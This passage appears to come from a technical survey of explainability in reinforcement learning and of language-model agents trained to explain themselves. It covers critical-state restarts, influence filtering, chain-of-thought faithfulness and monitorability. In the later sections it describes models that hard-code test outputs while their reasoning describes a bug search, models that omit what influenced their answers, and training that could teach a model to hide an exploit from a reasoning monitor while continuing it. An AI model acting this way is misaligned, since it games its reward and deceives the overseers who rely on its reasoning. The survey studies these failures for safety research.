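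The simplified mask relies on the assumption that random actions are never better on average than the policy's own. That may be false for the agents that most need help. Suppose an agent always turns into a wall at one junction. A random action would do better there, so the mask network learns to replace the agent's action and rates the junction as unimportant. The agent would then be unlikely to restart from the junction, even though it makes its worst mistake there. The original StateMask objective avoids this problem. The two masks had similar fidelity scores on the agents tested, so the problem may have been rare.

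The theoretical guarantee bounds how far the retrained policy can fall short of the optimal one from ordinary starts:

$$V^*(\rho) - V'(\rho) \le O\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \max_s \frac{d^*(s)}{\hat d(s)}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of ordinary starting states, and $\epsilon$ limits how much the retrained policy could still gain by improving single actions. The optimal policy visits state $s$ with frequency $d^*(s)$, and the mask selects it with frequency $\hat d(s)$. Restarting therefore helps most if it brings the agent to all the states the optimal policy would visit. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 10,000, so the bound is very loose.

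*RICE* also claims that selecting states with the mask gives a tighter bound than selecting them at random. The argument relies on a state's importance being proportional to $Q$, but the mask estimates how much better the agent's action is than a random one. For example, a state in which every action earns 100 has a high $Q$ but no importance by the mask's measure.

The argument also assumes that a better policy always covers the optimal policy's states at least as well as a worse one. Suppose room A contains a reward of 2 that is hard to reach, and room B contains an easy reward of 1. An agent that always goes to B earns 1. An agent that goes to each room half the time, and always fails in A, earns 0.5 on average. The second agent is worse, but only it visits the room that the optimal policy would choose.

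The experiments compare restarts from critical states with restarts from randomly chosen states the agent had visited. Both use the same mixture of starts and the same exploration reward. The table gives the mean reward or, for malware, the success rate in percent.

| Task | Before | More PPO training | Random states | Critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
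| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.11 | −2.66 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 14.9 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
| Network defence | −23.6 | −23.6 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
| Driving | 10.3 | 13.4 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
| Malware | 42.2 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 57.5 |

Critical states gave the best result in every task. In the first four, which are simulated robots, random states produced 86% to 94% of that improvement, so the explanation contributed little. The explanation mattered much more in the other four. In driving, random states produced only a fifth of the improvement, and in network defence they made the agent worse. Including the random baseline gives better evidence than comparing with ordinary training alone, because it shows how much of the gain depends on which states the mask selects.

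The mask network describes the original policy, and the published procedure doesn't retrain it as the policy improves. Explaining the improved policy therefore requires training a new mask network.

### Masking the screen during training

Saliency-guided Q-networks, which Bertoin and colleagues introduced in 2022, use a saliency map to change how an agent learns from images. The method calculates the map from the gradients of the agent's own critic and hides all but the most salient pixels. It then trains the critic to give the masked image the same value as the full one, by adding a loss of the form

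$$\big(Q(s,a) - Q(M \odot s,\, a)\big)^2$$

where $M$ is the mask. A second loss trains the image encoder to predict the map. The purpose is to make the agent ignore the background, so that it still performs well when the background changes.

Unlike a post-hoc method, which only adjusts the map to fit the critic, this loss also adjusts the critic to fit the map. If training succeeds, hiding the dim pixels makes little difference to the critic's estimate, so the map becomes more faithful in that respect. But the map again explains the critic, and a policy trained alongside the critic may still respond to pixels outside the mask.

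### Choosing which experiences and steps to learn from

Importance weights can also apply to the agent's training data. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) calculate how much each record of experience helped or harmed a PPO update. A record contains a state, an action, the reward and the estimated advantage $\hat A$. Its influence is

$$I_i = \sum_k \big\langle \nabla_\theta f(\theta_k),\ \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta_k) \big\rangle, \qquad f(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \hat A(s,a)\big]$$

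where $L_i$ is the PPO objective for record $i$, and the sum covers the training steps that used it. The inner product is positive if learning from the record moves the parameters in a direction that increases $f$, which stands in for the return. To find out what produced a particular action instead, $f$ can be the log-probability of that action.

These scores explain how the agent learned a behaviour rather than which inputs it responds to now. In a driving simulation, Hu and colleagues traced how an agent learned to slow down behind another car. Early in training, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had gone well or another action had gone badly, regardless of the traffic. Later, in most of them the agent was also following a car.

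The most harmful records tended to have inaccurate advantages. In FrozenLake, a small grid world, Hu and colleagues estimated the true advantages by repeated simulation and found that many of these records had advantages with the wrong sign. When they removed the records with negative influence from a single round of training and repeated the round from the same starting parameters, the return consistently improved. This directly tests whether the removed records were harmful as a group, but it doesn't verify the score of any one record.

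Filtering records in every round let agents match ordinary PPO in 20% to 67% fewer rounds across six kinds of environment. Removing a similar number of records at random made learning worse than ordinary PPO, so the gain didn't come from using less data. The results are averages over three seeds, and Hu and colleagues report the best filtering fraction for each environment, which favours their method. They also used a similar filter to train a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to be less toxic, and cut the total running time to about a quarter.

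In a language-model agent, a natural unit of importance is a step such as a web search. *CARL* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that answer questions by searching and reading. The usual algorithm, GRPO, compares several complete attempts at the same question and gives every step in an attempt the same credit. *CARL* defines a state's criticality as the standard deviation of the final reward when the agent chooses its next action again and then continues deterministically. Of 294 states from 70 questions, more than half were states where the choice of action had almost no effect on the outcome, and about 10% had a standard deviation above 0.4.

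Measuring criticality throughout training would take a lot of computation, so CARL uses the uncertainty (entropy) of the agent's next action as a rough substitute. In uncertain states, it tries several alternative actions and credits each with the change in expected reward that follows. It updates the model only at states where it tried more than one action. The reported effect size means that a randomly chosen critical state would have higher entropy than a randomly chosen non-critical state about 71% of the time.

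With a 4-billion-parameter model and up to 32 actions per question, CARL raised the average F1 score from 57.4 to 59.2 while updating on 72% fewer actions. With up to 10 actions, the full method scored 58.4. Updating on every step lowered the score to 57.5, choosing branch points at random lowered it to 56.2, and giving all the steps in an attempt the same credit lowered it to 52.9. Most of the benefit therefore came from giving individual actions their own credit, and only a small part came from leaving out steps considered unimportant.

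### How weights can confirm themselves

Weights that steer learning also affect the data from which the agent calculates later weights, so an early mistake can produce experience that seems to justify it. Li and colleagues remove one such feedback loop by leaving the value critic unweighted, but another remains because the weights shape the policy, which determines the experience the critic learns from.

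Suppose an agent can take a safe reward of 0.6 or open one of two doors. One door contains a reward of 1 and the other contains nothing. A sign, which is equally likely to read 0 or 1, shows which door has the reward. An agent that reads the sign can always earn 1, but one that ignores it earns 0.5 on average from a door, so it prefers the safe reward.

Once the agent mostly takes the safe reward, and tries both doors equally often when it explores, its expected return is the same whichever way the sign reads. The sign's Shapley value is therefore zero. In a method like RSA2C, its weight falls to the minimum, and what the agent learns under one reading carries over almost completely to the other. Opening the correct door has an advantage of 0.4, and opening the same door under the other reading has an advantage of −0.6. With a weight of 0.1, the combined push towards the correct door is

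$$0.4 - 0.95 \times 0.6 = -0.17$$

so the agent learns to avoid it. With a weight of 2, the push is $0.4 - 0.37 \times 0.6 = 0.18$, and the agent learns to use the sign.

In this example, the critic is accurate and the Shapley values are exact. The sign's low weight is correct because the sign doesn't affect the value of the current policy. The problem is that the method uses this fact about the current policy to determine what the next policy can learn. Better estimates of the weights would not fix it.

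Filtering records can go wrong in a similar way, because Hu and colleagues judge each record against the same batch of advantage estimates that may contain the errors. For example, a batch might hold ten records of the same action in the same state. The action is good, but only three records have the correct sign, with estimated advantages of 2. The other seven have estimates of −1, so the average is −0.1. At the start of the update, a record's influence has the same sign as its own estimate multiplied by this average, so the three correct records count as harmful. Removing them lowers the average to −1, and the agent learns to avoid a good action ten times as strongly. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that individual estimates are noisy but argue that the batch as a whole is usually reliable. Their returns suggest that the batches were reliable in the environments they tested, but they also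 found that removing every record with negative influence was often not the best choice.

CARL may overlook an agent's confident mistakes. Suppose an agent chooses a useless search 99% of the time, and the alternative would always lead to the right answer. The step is decisive, but the agent nearly always repeats the same search when it chooses again, so the reward rarely changes. The standard deviation of the reward is only 0.10, compared with 0.50 if the agent chose each search half the time, and the entropy of its choice is 8% as high. CARL would be unlikely to try the alternative or update the agent at that step, so the mistake could persist.

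These methods reduce the risk in several ways. RSA2C keeps every weight above zero, *RICE* keeps ordinary starts in the mixture and rewards exploration, and the best-performing version of Shen and colleagues' method begins half of the attempts from scratch. None of these experiments starts with deliberately wrong weights to see whether the agent recovers. This would be easy to test. In the door example, an experimenter could begin training with the sign's weight at the minimum in some runs and at 2 in others, then compare the returns after the weights have had time to adjust.

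### Separating better learning from a true explanation

An explanation can correctly identify a critical state and still be useless for learning. *RICE* acknowledges that the agent may already take the best action in a critical state, in which case restarting from it teaches the agent little. For example, a driving agent's success might depend completely on braking at a red light, which it already does perfectly.

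Weights can also improve learning without being a true explanation, for example by happening to correct for the units in which the designer measured each feature. An experimenter could check for this by shuffling RSA2C's learned weights among the features. This would keep their overall size, and so roughly how far updates spread, but attach them to the wrong features. If the agent learned just as well, it would not have mattered which features had the large weights. The comparison with equal weights doesn't settle the question, because it changes both how much the weights vary and which features get the larger ones.

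Even if shuffling the weights ruined the agent's return, the original weights might only be good settings for learning. Testing them as an explanation requires a direct comparison with whatever they are supposed to explain. Li and colleagues already have a suitable task for the critic. To check their convergence result, they trained RSA2C to balance a simplified pole on a cart, a problem for which mathematicians can calculate the optimal value function exactly. It has the form $s^\top P s$, where $P$ is a known matrix. If each feature averages zero over the states visited, the correct KME Shapley values for this function are

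$$\Phi_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\big(s_i s_j - \mathbb{E}[s_i s_j]\big)$$

Once the agent was close to optimal, its importances could be compared with these values feature by feature, but Li and colleagues used the task only to measure how close its return came to the optimum.

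## Language-model agents trained to explain themselves

A language model can write its explanation in ordinary words, instead of giving numerical importance weights that a person has to interpret. The same network can produce both the explanation and the action, and reinforcement learning can train either or both.

The explanatory text can come before the action or after it. Write $x$ for the input, $a$ for the action (which may be the answer to a question) and $z$ for the text. A reasoning model writes first and then acts:

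$$z \sim \pi_\theta(z \mid x), \qquad a \sim \pi_\theta(a \mid x, z)$$

Researchers call this text a chain of thought. It can carry part of the computation that leads to the action, but the model still has $x$ when it acts, so it may make little use of $z$, like the agents in the causal self-talk experiments that kept their memories. A model can also act first and explain afterwards:

$$a \sim \pi_\theta(a \mid x), \qquad z \sim \pi_\theta(z \mid x, a)$$

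Here the explanation $z$ cannot have caused the action $a$, though it may still describe the cause correctly. As with any explanation that cannot affect the action, an experimenter has to test it by editing the agent's input rather than the explanation.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found signs that a model can form its decision during its reasoning. Their agent follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak. They used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters that can act with or without reasoning, and trained small classifiers to predict the decision from its activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.664 just before the reasoning began, close to the 0.631 that a classifier reached from the input text alone. They were still near that level three quarters of the way through the reasoning, and reached 0.976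 at the end. In a version fine-tuned to decide without reasoning, the score was 0.997 before the model had written anything. By the end of the reasoning, though, the text may already state the decision, and the classifier could be detecting that statement.

### What outcome rewards do to reasoning

Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding only the final answer. If the reward $R(a)$ depends only on the action and $b$ is the average reward, the gradient of the expected reward is

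$$\mathbb{E}\Big[(R(a) - b)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, z)\big)\Big]$$

The first gradient term makes the whole reasoning text more likely whenever the answer does better than average, regardless of the text's content. Suppose an exam question comes with a note that a professor thinks the answer is B, and B is correct. In one attempt the model writes that the professor is probably right, and in another it invents a historical fact. Both attempts end in B, so training reinforces both texts, and it favors honest reasoning only if that reasoning leads to better answers.

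*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that models search for answers to science questions by guessing and checking because a searched answer earns the same reward as a derived one, and guessing always beats giving up. The paper doesn't test this. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) studies a similar problem in code repair, where a model earns reward by passing tests it can see. The model may hard-code the expected outputs while its reasoning describes a search for the bug.

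In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), Foutter, Cercola and colleagues looked for a link between reasoning and results in Alpamayo, a driving model that writes a short piece of reasoning before it outputs the car's path. An annotator compared the model's reasoning on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The paths often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

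Reasoning models nevertheless seem to acknowledge what influences their answers more often than earlier language models did. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added cues to multiple-choice exam questions and selected the cases where a model switched to the answer the cue suggested. A second language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the cue's influence. Merely repeating the cue didn't count. The table shows the percentage of these cases in which each of three early reasoning models acknowledged the cue's influence.

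| Cue | Qwen | Gemini | DeepSeek-R1 | Best non-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| A black square beside the answer | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
| A long argument for the answer | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| An answer inserted as the model's own | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

When a user asked "Are you sure?", the models almost never acknowledged in their reasoning that the question had changed their answer. The models switched answers 10% to 30% of the time with a cue and 1% to 5% of the time without one. Some of the switches Chua and Evans counted therefore had nothing to do with the cue, so the true rates of acknowledgement may be a little higher.

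Chua and Evans suspect that the difference comes from how developers trained the models. Non-reasoning models usually learn from a reward model that scores the whole response, including the reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1's rewards depended mainly on whether the answer was correct. Chua and Evans didn't have the developers' reward models, so they asked GPT-4o to score pairs of responses to the same question. It strongly preferred responses that didn't mention the cue's influence. This evidence is indirect, since GPT-4o may judge responses differently from the developers' reward models. Chua and Evans also suggest that outcome rewards may encourage models to write down relevant factors because doing so helps them answer correctly.

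The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise finds that reasoning models are more faithful than other language models, but not always faithful. Another survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), cites evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model rely more on hints without making its reasoning disclose them proportionally more often.

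### Training explanations to match behaviour

A developer who wants faithful explanations can reward them directly, but needs some measure of what influenced the model. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) measure this by editing the input. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. If inserting the word "secretly" changes the model's answer to say that Jordan wants to take credit, then a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention that word.

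Let $I = 1$ if the insertion changes the decision and $M = 1$ if the explanation mentions it, with both 0 otherwise. The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M = I \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model first makes a decision, then explains it in response to a new prompt that includes the decision. The training method, GRPO, compares 16 explanations of the same decision and updates the model only on the explanation text. Half the insertions in the data are influential, so always or never mentioning the insertion gives an average reward of 0.5. This avoids the flaw in tests that count only omissions, which an explanation can pass by repeating the whole input.

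Before training, the correlation between whether an insertion influenced the model and whether the model mentioned it was near zero. After training, it was 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B when the insertions were random words, and 0.664 and 0.607 when they were opinions, such as a teacher's belief about the answer. If a model mentions half the insertions, a correlation of $\varphi$ means that mention and influence agree in $(1+\varphi)/2$ of cases, so these results correspond to 70% to 83% agreement, compared with 50% for guessing.

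The gain carried over to question sets that Cheah and colleagues had not used in training, with correlations of up to 0.691, but it hardly carried over to other kinds of insertion. Llama trained on random words reached a correlation of 0.178 on opinions. Llama trained on opinions showed no similar effect on random words, and Qwen showed none in either direction.

As a comparison, they used supervised training to teach the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed the decision. The models learned this but still failed to mention the influence in their explanations. The text gives the same figures for this yes-or-no task, 0.664, 0.607 and 0.691, as for the explanations trained with reinforcement learning. Since the two tasks measure different things, one set may be a copying mistake.

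It is also unclear how much training changed the models' decisions. Training used only the explanation text, but the same parameters produce the decisions. The influence labels came from the model before training, and Cheah and colleagues warn that decisions could have drifted towards these old labels, which would raise the score without making the explanations more honest. They didn't measure the drift or its effect on accuracy. The paper is inconsistent about whether the final scores use the trained model's decisions or the original's. If they use the original's, the trained model may be giving good explanations of decisions it no longer makes.

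Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, allow either side to change. Their method asks a model for a general description of its behaviour and, in a separate prompt, for an example of that behaviour. It then rewards agreement between the two. The loss is

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{behaviour}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{explanation}}$$

With $\lambda = 0$, training adjusts the description to fit the behaviour. With $\lambda = 1$, it adjusts the behaviour to fit the description.

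In their first experiment, a language model learned to imitate 100 named coins with different probabilities of heads, and then had to state those probabilities. Only the explanations were trained. If the model produces $h$ heads in $n$ flips and states a probability $p$, its reward is the log-likelihood

$$h \log p + (n-h)\log(1-p)$$

which is highest at $p = h/n$. The best answer is therefore the frequency with which the model itself produces heads. On ten coins that this training never used, the fit between the stated probabilities and the model's own flips rose from an $R^2$ of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. A model trained on the true probabilities of the other 90 coins reached 0.62.

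The second experiment used requests that a model might refuse. Llama 3.1 8B described in two or three sentences its rule for handling a category of request. The same model, prompted to judge from several ethical viewpoints, scored whether its responses followed that rule. In one case the rule prohibited discriminatory text, but the model wrote some when asked. Training the explanation would correct the rule to match what the model does, and training the behaviour would make the model refuse.

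Pres and colleagues tested the rules on 400 new requests. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, predicted whether Llama would refuse each one, with and without seeing the rule. The predictive gain is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with the rule} - \text{accuracy without it}}{1 - \text{accuracy without it}}$$

so a negative value means that the rule misled the predictor. In a second test, Gemini wrote requests that Llama should refuse according to its own rule, and Pres and colleagues measured how often it did. They also measured how often harmful requests succeeded on a standard safety test, and how often the model refused harmless ones.

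| Trained | Predictive gain | Refused as the rule predicts | Harmful requests that succeed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.09 | 36% | 15% | – |
| Explanations | 0.81 | 92% | – | 3% |
| Both | 0.66 | 91% | 3.5% | 7% |
| Behaviour | −0.29 | 62% | 0.5% | 10% |

Training the explanations made the rules much better at predicting behaviour, on new requests and with a predictor that wasn't used in the reward. Training only the behaviour made the model safer but the rules less predictive. A judge rewarded a control model for good responses without seeing any stated rule. This model did slightly better than the behaviour-trained model on the second test, so the improvement on that test didn't depend on the rule. Behaviour training raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%, although according to the abstract they did not increase substantially.

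Training only the explanations also somewhat lowered the success rate of harmful requests, even though the loss included an extra term meant to keep behaviour unchanged. It is hard to change only the explanations or only the behaviour when one network produces both.

A rule can also agree with a model's behaviour without being informative. Without further constraints, models often ended up giving the rule "be safe" for every situation, which fits almost any behaviour. Pres and colleagues prevented this with more structured questions and extra rewards. The problem came back with Qwen3-8B, which complied so often that the training data contained too few refusals to test a rule's limits. Even an accurate rule can predict when the model will refuse without identifying what in the request led to the refusal.

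A third approach is to leave the agent alone and train a separate language model to explain it. This also works for agents that don't produce language. In *Translate Policy to Language* (2025), Yang, Zeng and colleagues explain decisions in StarCraft II battles as well as answers to exam and mathematics questions. The explainer receives the situation $c$ but not the decision $a$. Sentence $k$ of its explanation earns the increase in the probability that a reader would assign to the actual decision:

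$$r_k = p(a \mid c, z_1, \dots, z_k) - p(a \mid c, z_1, \dots, z_{k-1})$$

These rewards sum to the total increase from the first sentence to the last. Three language models are used in place of human readers, and another network learns to imitate the spread of their judgements while filtering out some of the noise.

The explanations were tested on readers that had not supplied the reward. GPT-4o correctly inferred the StarCraft decision from them in 76.4% of cases, compared with 64.0% when the three models' raw judgements served as the reward and 72.2% for the strongest alternative method. The corresponding figures for mathematics were 80.4%, 69.4% and 76.3%. Masking any explicit statement of the decision lowered accuracy by only 2 to 4 points. In a study with 45 people, readers of these explanations correctly predicted 89.2% of the mathematics answers, compared with 63.5% for the best alternative.

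All these tests measure simulatability. The explainer never reads the agent's network, and for the robot whose two sensors always agree, it would earn the same reward for naming either sensor. In the published exam examples, the decision to infer is the correct answer to the question, so an explainer could also score well by learning to answer the questions.

### Rewarding the reasoning before the action

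Training an agent's reasoning is riskier than training a separate explanation, because it can directly change the agent's actions. It could also make those actions depend more on the reasoning text, which rewarding an explanation written after the action cannot do.

Foutter and colleagues train a driving model that writes a scene description, a justification and a planned manoeuvre before it outputs a path. Their critic, called Pinocchio, checks five pairs of these for consistency, including whether the description matches the camera image and whether the path matches the justification. (This is not the critic of an actor-critic method.) Leaving out a term for correct formatting, the reward is

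$$-\text{error}(a, a^*) + \sum_{(u,v)} \log c_\phi(u,v)$$

where $a^*$ is the path that an expert driver took and $c_\phi(u,v)$ is the critic's probability that $u$ and $v$ are consistent. The critic is a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model that learned from labels by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair, and the critic's own balanced accuracy was 87%.

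Foutter and colleagues trained their models on scenes from the United States and tested them on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. They trained all versions below except the first with reinforcement learning, starting from the same model.

| Reward | Path error | Consistent overall |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Path error only | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Match with expert reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% |
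| Reasoning that predicts the answer | 5.55 | 25.0% |
| Effect of swapping the reasoning | 4.20 | 43.9% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% |

Both the reasoning and the driving changed. Pinocchio's lead over the second-best method came from paths that fitted the text better. The method that rewarded a match with expert reasoning described the scene more accurately, with 76.9% of its descriptions matching the image compared with 69.2%.

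Gemini labelled the critic's training data and also judged these results, so the evaluation shares any blind spots in the reward, and the 61.4% is not independent evidence of faithfulness. A further test used 66 German scenes to which Gemini had added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists. The model trained with Pinocchio responded appropriately in both its reasoning and its path in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.5% or 4.6% for the alternatives. The paper calls this a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo, but that is five scenes instead of three, again judged by Gemini.

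Consistency also can't establish that the model used its reasoning. Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful policy would always pass their checks, but acknowledge that an unfaithful one could pass too, by computing the path straight from the image and writing text to match. They define faithfulness by an intervention: if someone changes the planned manoeuvre from keeping the lane to turning right, the car should turn right. Their reported tests change the scene rather than the planned manoeuvre.

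Mendi and Bent tried to reward something closer to this property in their speaking agent. Their reward is

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct decision}]\,(1 + 0.3\, d)$$

where $d = 1$ if cutting the reasoning short would have changed the decision. It had no measurable benefit. The macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to speaking and staying silent, was 0.536 before reinforcement learning, 0.520 after training for accuracy alone, and 0.549 and 0.500 for two versions with the bonus. A version fine-tuned to decide without any reasoning scored 0.620.

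Cutting the reasoning short can change a decision for reasons other than the missing content. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B speaks at almost every opportunity, and interrupting its reasoning also makes it speak more often. Stopping the original model's reasoning halfway changed 27.7% of its decisions, while replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. The difference of 12.6 percentage points estimates how much the content of the first half contributes to the decision. The bonus doesn't make this correction, so it can reward a model whose decisions depend on having some text in that position, regardless of the content.

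They repeated the training three times with each reward and measured the same difference, in percentage points:

| Run | Accuracy only | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| 2 | −7.0 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 11.0 | 6.3 |

A researcher who trained each version only once might have got the second row and reported a gain of 18 points, or the third row and reported a loss of nearly 5. Each of the six results was statistically significant by itself, because the usual test treats each conversation as a separate observation and does not account for the randomness of training. Mendi and Bent conclude that researchers should compare rewards across independent training runs. All six results were also below the original model's 12.6.

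This warning applies to the other studies. Cheah and colleagues calculate their confidence intervals by resampling test examples, and Foutter and colleagues take their consistency scores from a single trial.

Part of the difficulty in Why2Speak comes from the training algorithm, GRPO, which compares groups of attempts. If every attempt in a group chooses the same wrong action, they all earn zero and the model learns nothing from them. At first, about 15 of every 16 groups produced no update. More varied sampling reduced this to about 3 in 16, but performance plateaued at the same level.

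### The dispute over rewarding reasoning text

The main argument against rewarding reasoning text is that people want to read it to detect misbehaviour. According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a model's reasoning often reveals that it is exploiting a flaw in its reward when doing so takes several steps, though less often when the exploit is simple. Suppose a developer adds a grader that reads the reasoning and gives it a score $G(z)$, so that training maximises

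$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(a) + \beta\, G(z)\big]$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the grader's score counts. For any given action, the model now earns more by writing text that the grader prefers. If the grader penalises text that mentions an exploit, the reward goes up when the model stops exploiting the flaw, but it also goes up when only the text changes. The developer would then lose the evidence without fixing the behaviour. As with the encoding that can develop between a selector and a predictor, nobody has to intend this for training to produce it.

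GPT-4o preferred responses that left out a cue's influence, which suggests that an ordinary grader could push agents to omit such influences from their explanations. The bonus in *Why2Speak* illustrates a different failure, since even a reward based on interventions can measure the wrong thing.

While training some recent models with reinforcement learning, OpenAI accidentally gave the language models that graded their work access to their reasoning. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the reasoning harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses that evidence, and the reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. So a grader's access to reasoning doesn't always cause obvious damage, but this is only weak evidence that a grader designed to score the reasoning itself would be harmless.

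One argument for training faithfulness directly is that leaving the reasoning unrewarded doesn't make it honest. Outcome rewards reinforce false reasoning as readily as true reasoning when both lead to the right answer, and *Right Answer, Wrong Method* recommends penalising a bad process as well as a bad outcome. A reward also doesn't have to depend on how convincing the text sounds. Cheah and colleagues compare an explanation with the measured effect of an edit, and in the coin experiment the model gets the most reward by stating the frequency of its own flips, so in both cases a false explanation loses reward even if it is polished.

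Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what a grader compares the text with. A grader that sees only the text can reward only plausibility, while one that compares the text with measured behaviour can reward accuracy, but only about that behaviour. Under Cheah and colleagues' grading, an explanation that correctly names the word "secretly" as influential gets full reward even if its account of why the word mattered is wrong.

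A developer could try to satisfy both sides by rewarding explanations written in a separate prompt and leaving alone the reasoning that comes before the action. Cheah and colleagues' explanations and the rules in *Self-CTRL* already have this form. But the same parameters produce the reasoning, so training the explanations may still change it, and neither study examined whether the reasoning became less informative. Applying Chua and Evans's tests to the reasoning before and after such training would show whether it did.

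Both policies require the model to reason in text. In The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), AI safety researchers say that OpenAI's Astra model appears to do less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor. In a 2025 position paper, he and his co-authors asked developers to evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models' reasoning. OpenAI has released datasets and code for such evaluations and added results to the published documentation of several earlier models, including o3 and GPT-5. These evaluations can show whether monitorability has declined from one model to the next, but rewarding honest text can't recover reasoning that the model never writes down.

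## Comparing the two approaches fairly

Joint training changes the policy as well as its explanation. When researchers find that a built-in explanation is more faithful than a post-hoc one, they have usually explained two different policies, and the jointly trained one may be easier to explain. For example, a penalty on mask size pushes a policy towards using fewer inputs, and almost any method can explain a policy with three important inputs better than one with thirty.

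### A two-by-two design

To separate these effects, an experimenter can train one policy normally and another with an explanation module, then apply the same post-hoc method to both. The two policies should have the same architecture and similar returns, so that joint training is the main difference. The experimenter must also test all the explanations in the same way. Overwriting the explanation to see whether the policy's action changes would be unfair, because a post-hoc explanation always fails that test. A fairer test is to change the policy's inputs and check whether the explanation correctly indicated what the policy would do.

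The design has four cells, but one is normally empty, because an ordinary policy has no built-in explanation. Write $F$ for the faithfulness score:

$$F_{\text{joint, built-in}} - F_{\text{ordinary, post-hoc}} = \big[F_{\text{joint, built-in}} - F_{\text{joint, post-hoc}}\big] + \big[F_{\text{joint, post-hoc}} - F_{\text{ordinary, post-hoc}}\big]$$

Most comparisons report only the total difference between a jointly trained policy with its built-in explanation and a separately trained policy explained afterwards. This difference has two parts. Comparing the built-in explanation with a post-hoc one for the same jointly trained policy shows whether the built-in explanation is better. Applying the same post-hoc method to both policies shows whether joint training made the policy easier to explain.

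In this invented example, each explanation lists three inputs, and its score is the share of the policy's total response that comes from those three. The ordinary policy responds equally to ten inputs, so each accounts for 10%. The jointly trained policy responds to only four, which account for 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Its built-in explanation lists the first, second and fourth. The post-hoc method lists the best possible three for each policy.

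| Invented scores | Built-in explanation | Post-hoc explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | – | 0.3 |
| Jointly trained policy | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The usual comparison is 0.8 for the built-in explanation against 0.3 for the post-hoc method. This difference of 0.5 combines a gain of 0.6 from the simpler policy with a loss of 0.1 from the explanation. The built-in explanation made one mistake, while the post-hoc method made none. If both policies earn the same return, the simpler one is still worth having, but the post-hoc method is the better way to explain it.

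The experiment also needs several independent training runs, because joint training can produce a different policy each time. Mendi and Bent's speaking agents, for instance, gave opposite answers in different runs. Within each run, both kinds of explanation should describe the same trained policy.

### Attention in place of a separate explanation

The closest study to this design comes from supervised learning. In multiple instance learning, a model receives a bag of items with one label for the whole bag and must learn which items matter. *CAR-MIL* (2026) trains such a model with an extra term that shapes its attention. It was tested on bags of handwritten digits, where the digits that determine the label are known. The model's attention identified those digits better than both an ordinary model's attention and a perturbation explanation of that ordinary model.

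Because even the ordinary model has attention here, the comparison covers three of the four combinations of model and explanation method. The missing one is a perturbation explanation of the CAR-MIL model, which would show whether that model had become easier to explain by any method. The labels also record which digits ought to matter, so a faithful explanation of a model that had learned the wrong rule would score badly.

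*Intrinsic interpretability at parity* (2026), by Braakman and colleagues, applies reinforcement learning to the same kind of problem. A policy selects records about an online student, and a classifier predicts from those records whether the student will complete the course. An earlier version of the policy needed SHAP to explain its selections. Two new versions select records by attention, so their attention weights are available as soon as they act. They matched the earlier version's macro F1 scores, 0.92 on a summarised dataset and 0.80 on the full one, and cut explanation time by up to two orders of magnitude.

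This time saving is useful if teachers need explanations for thousands of students. But accuracy and speed don't show whether the attention weights are as faithful as the SHAP values they replace, and the two kinds of explanation describe different policies.

A follow-up, *Integrating Fairness and Explainability in a Multiple Instance Reinforcement Learning System* (Hinkenhuis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, October 2026), measures more properties of the selections. It keeps 20 of up to 39 records per student and adds a setting meant to trade accuracy for fairness by making the student's age, gender, home area and education harder to infer. Across five random seeds and four ways of combining the records, the setting had little effect. F1 stayed between 0.906 and 0.935, and only one of eight comparisons between the setting's two extremes showed a statistically significant difference in F1.

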